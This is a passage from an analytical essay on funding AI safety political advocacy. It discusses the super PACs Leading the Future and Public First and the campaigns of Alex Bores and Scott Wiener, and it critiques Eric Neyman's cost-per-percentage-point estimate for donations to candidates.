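His claim that advocates don't affect the total amount of opposition is less obviously right. Leading the Future started two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, and its founding donors gave it at least $75 million on top of what the companies already spent on lobbying. The donors might have created such a fund anyway, since the cryptocurrency industry had shown that the method worked, but it is at least as likely that they were responding to the state laws. Public First then formed to oppose Leading the Future, continuing the escalation from the other side.

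Retaliation against individual politicians has been narrower than its reputation suggests. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reported in June 2026 that Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed. Its campaign against him was modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 attack on Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, which cost more than $40 million. Some observers thought the attacks on Bores had mainly made him better known. Scott Wiener, who wrote two of California's AI safety bills, won his seat in Congress.

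Retaliation also causes problems for its funders, such as the staff anger that led Greg Brockman to withdraw his second gift. In Tullock's model, opponents cut back only when winning is no longer worth the expense. Brockman seems to have pulled back earlier, for reasons outside the model.

Advocates face a different danger if AI safety becomes one party's cause. A commenter on Green-Lowe's essay argued that working with the Biden administration had created lasting Republican opposition. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was weaker than that and that advocates could remedy it by insisting on sponsors from both parties. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium and the unanimous vote in the Illinois House suggest he was right, at least so far.

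Some of the risk falls on donors. Federal law makes gifts to candidates public, and Eric Neyman, who writes about political giving, guessed that the Trump administration was rejecting some job applicants who had donated to Democrats. If he is right, a donation could keep someone in the movement from becoming a government official, and people who could fill those jobs may be scarcer than money.

### What one estimate says a donation can buy

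No known published estimate covers the cost-effectiveness of lobbying for AI safety from start to finish. The most detailed similar attempt is Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), which he published the day Bores began his campaign for Congress.

Neyman assumed that each additional vote in the New York primary would cost $300, so $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes. He put the chance that 1,000 votes would decide the result in Bores's favour at 1.6 percent, which makes the cost about $190,000 per percentage point. He then made two adjustments:

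- Early money helps a candidate win endorsements and other donors, so he counted it double.
- Opponents might raise more money in reply, so he took off 10 percent.

The result was $105,000 per point, or $85,000 for gifts on the first day.

He also guessed that electing Bores would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 5,000, or 0.02 percentage points. He expected Bores to steer federal money towards AI safety, improve AI bills, and perhaps reach a higher office later. A commenter combined the two estimates and got a cost of $4 to $5 million for each 0.01 point of risk removed. The commenter had seen $100 million per 0.01 point used as the standard for a good bet, so the donation looked at least 20 times better.

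Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the first half of the calculation and found its structure reasonable. The result depended most on the cost of a vote, which was very uncertain. His middle estimates of that cost differed by a factor of ten, and his 50 percent interval for the cost of one point ran from $36,000 to $380,000. He thought the 10 percent allowance for the opponents' reply was too small, but he had no better figure. He did not check the effect on catastrophic risk, which is much harder to estimate.

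Bores lost by 39 percent to 35. Neyman had given him only a 20 percent chance, so his loss is weak evidence about the estimate. But super PACs that wanted AI safety rules spent $19 million on the race. At the estimated $105,000 per percentage point, that spending would have raised his chance of winning by 180 points, which is impossible. The estimate can therefore apply only to small, early gifts.

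Tullock's formula gives a rough idea of how much less the later money achieved. Leading the Future and Michael Bloomberg together spent $18.2 million against Bores or for his main opponent. With $19 million on Bores's side, one more percentage point costs about $760,000, seven times Neyman's figure. This estimate leaves out the campaigns' own funds and assumes a super PAC's dollar is as effective as any other.

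Electing Bores would also have done less good than a donor might have hoped, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had promised much the same AI rules. Neyman had counted the encouragement a victory would give other legislators as a benefit, but a well-publicised defeat could discourage them. In *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, published two days later, he rated a gift to Wiener 75 percent as good as one to Bores. Wiener won, but two races are far too few to judge the method.

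The only estimate for lobbying groups is an indirect guess. *Stop donating to AI safety research* quotes an estimate by Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, that gifts to politicians and PACs do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. Applied to the Bores figures, that implies $20 to $25 million for each 0.01 point of risk. This would still beat the $100 million standard, but the figure multiplies one person's guess by another's, and the essay quotes the factor of five without having verified it.

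Green-Lowe approached the question by estimating the benefits of a law. He valued a human life at $1 million, so a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths was worth $1 trillion. He put the cost of the strict rules his group wanted at about $1 billion a year for the industry and $60 million for the government. He did not estimate how much advocacy would raise the chance of such a law passing.

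With stakes that large, almost any estimate of how much advocacy raises the law's chance of passing would justify the spending. If advocacy raised that chance by only 0.05 percentage points, the effect Kang found for energy lobbying, the expected benefit would be $500 million. But for someone who thinks the law would prevent a thousandth as much harm, the expected benefit would be $500,000, slightly less than the Center for AI Policy reported spending on lobbying between 2024 and its closure.
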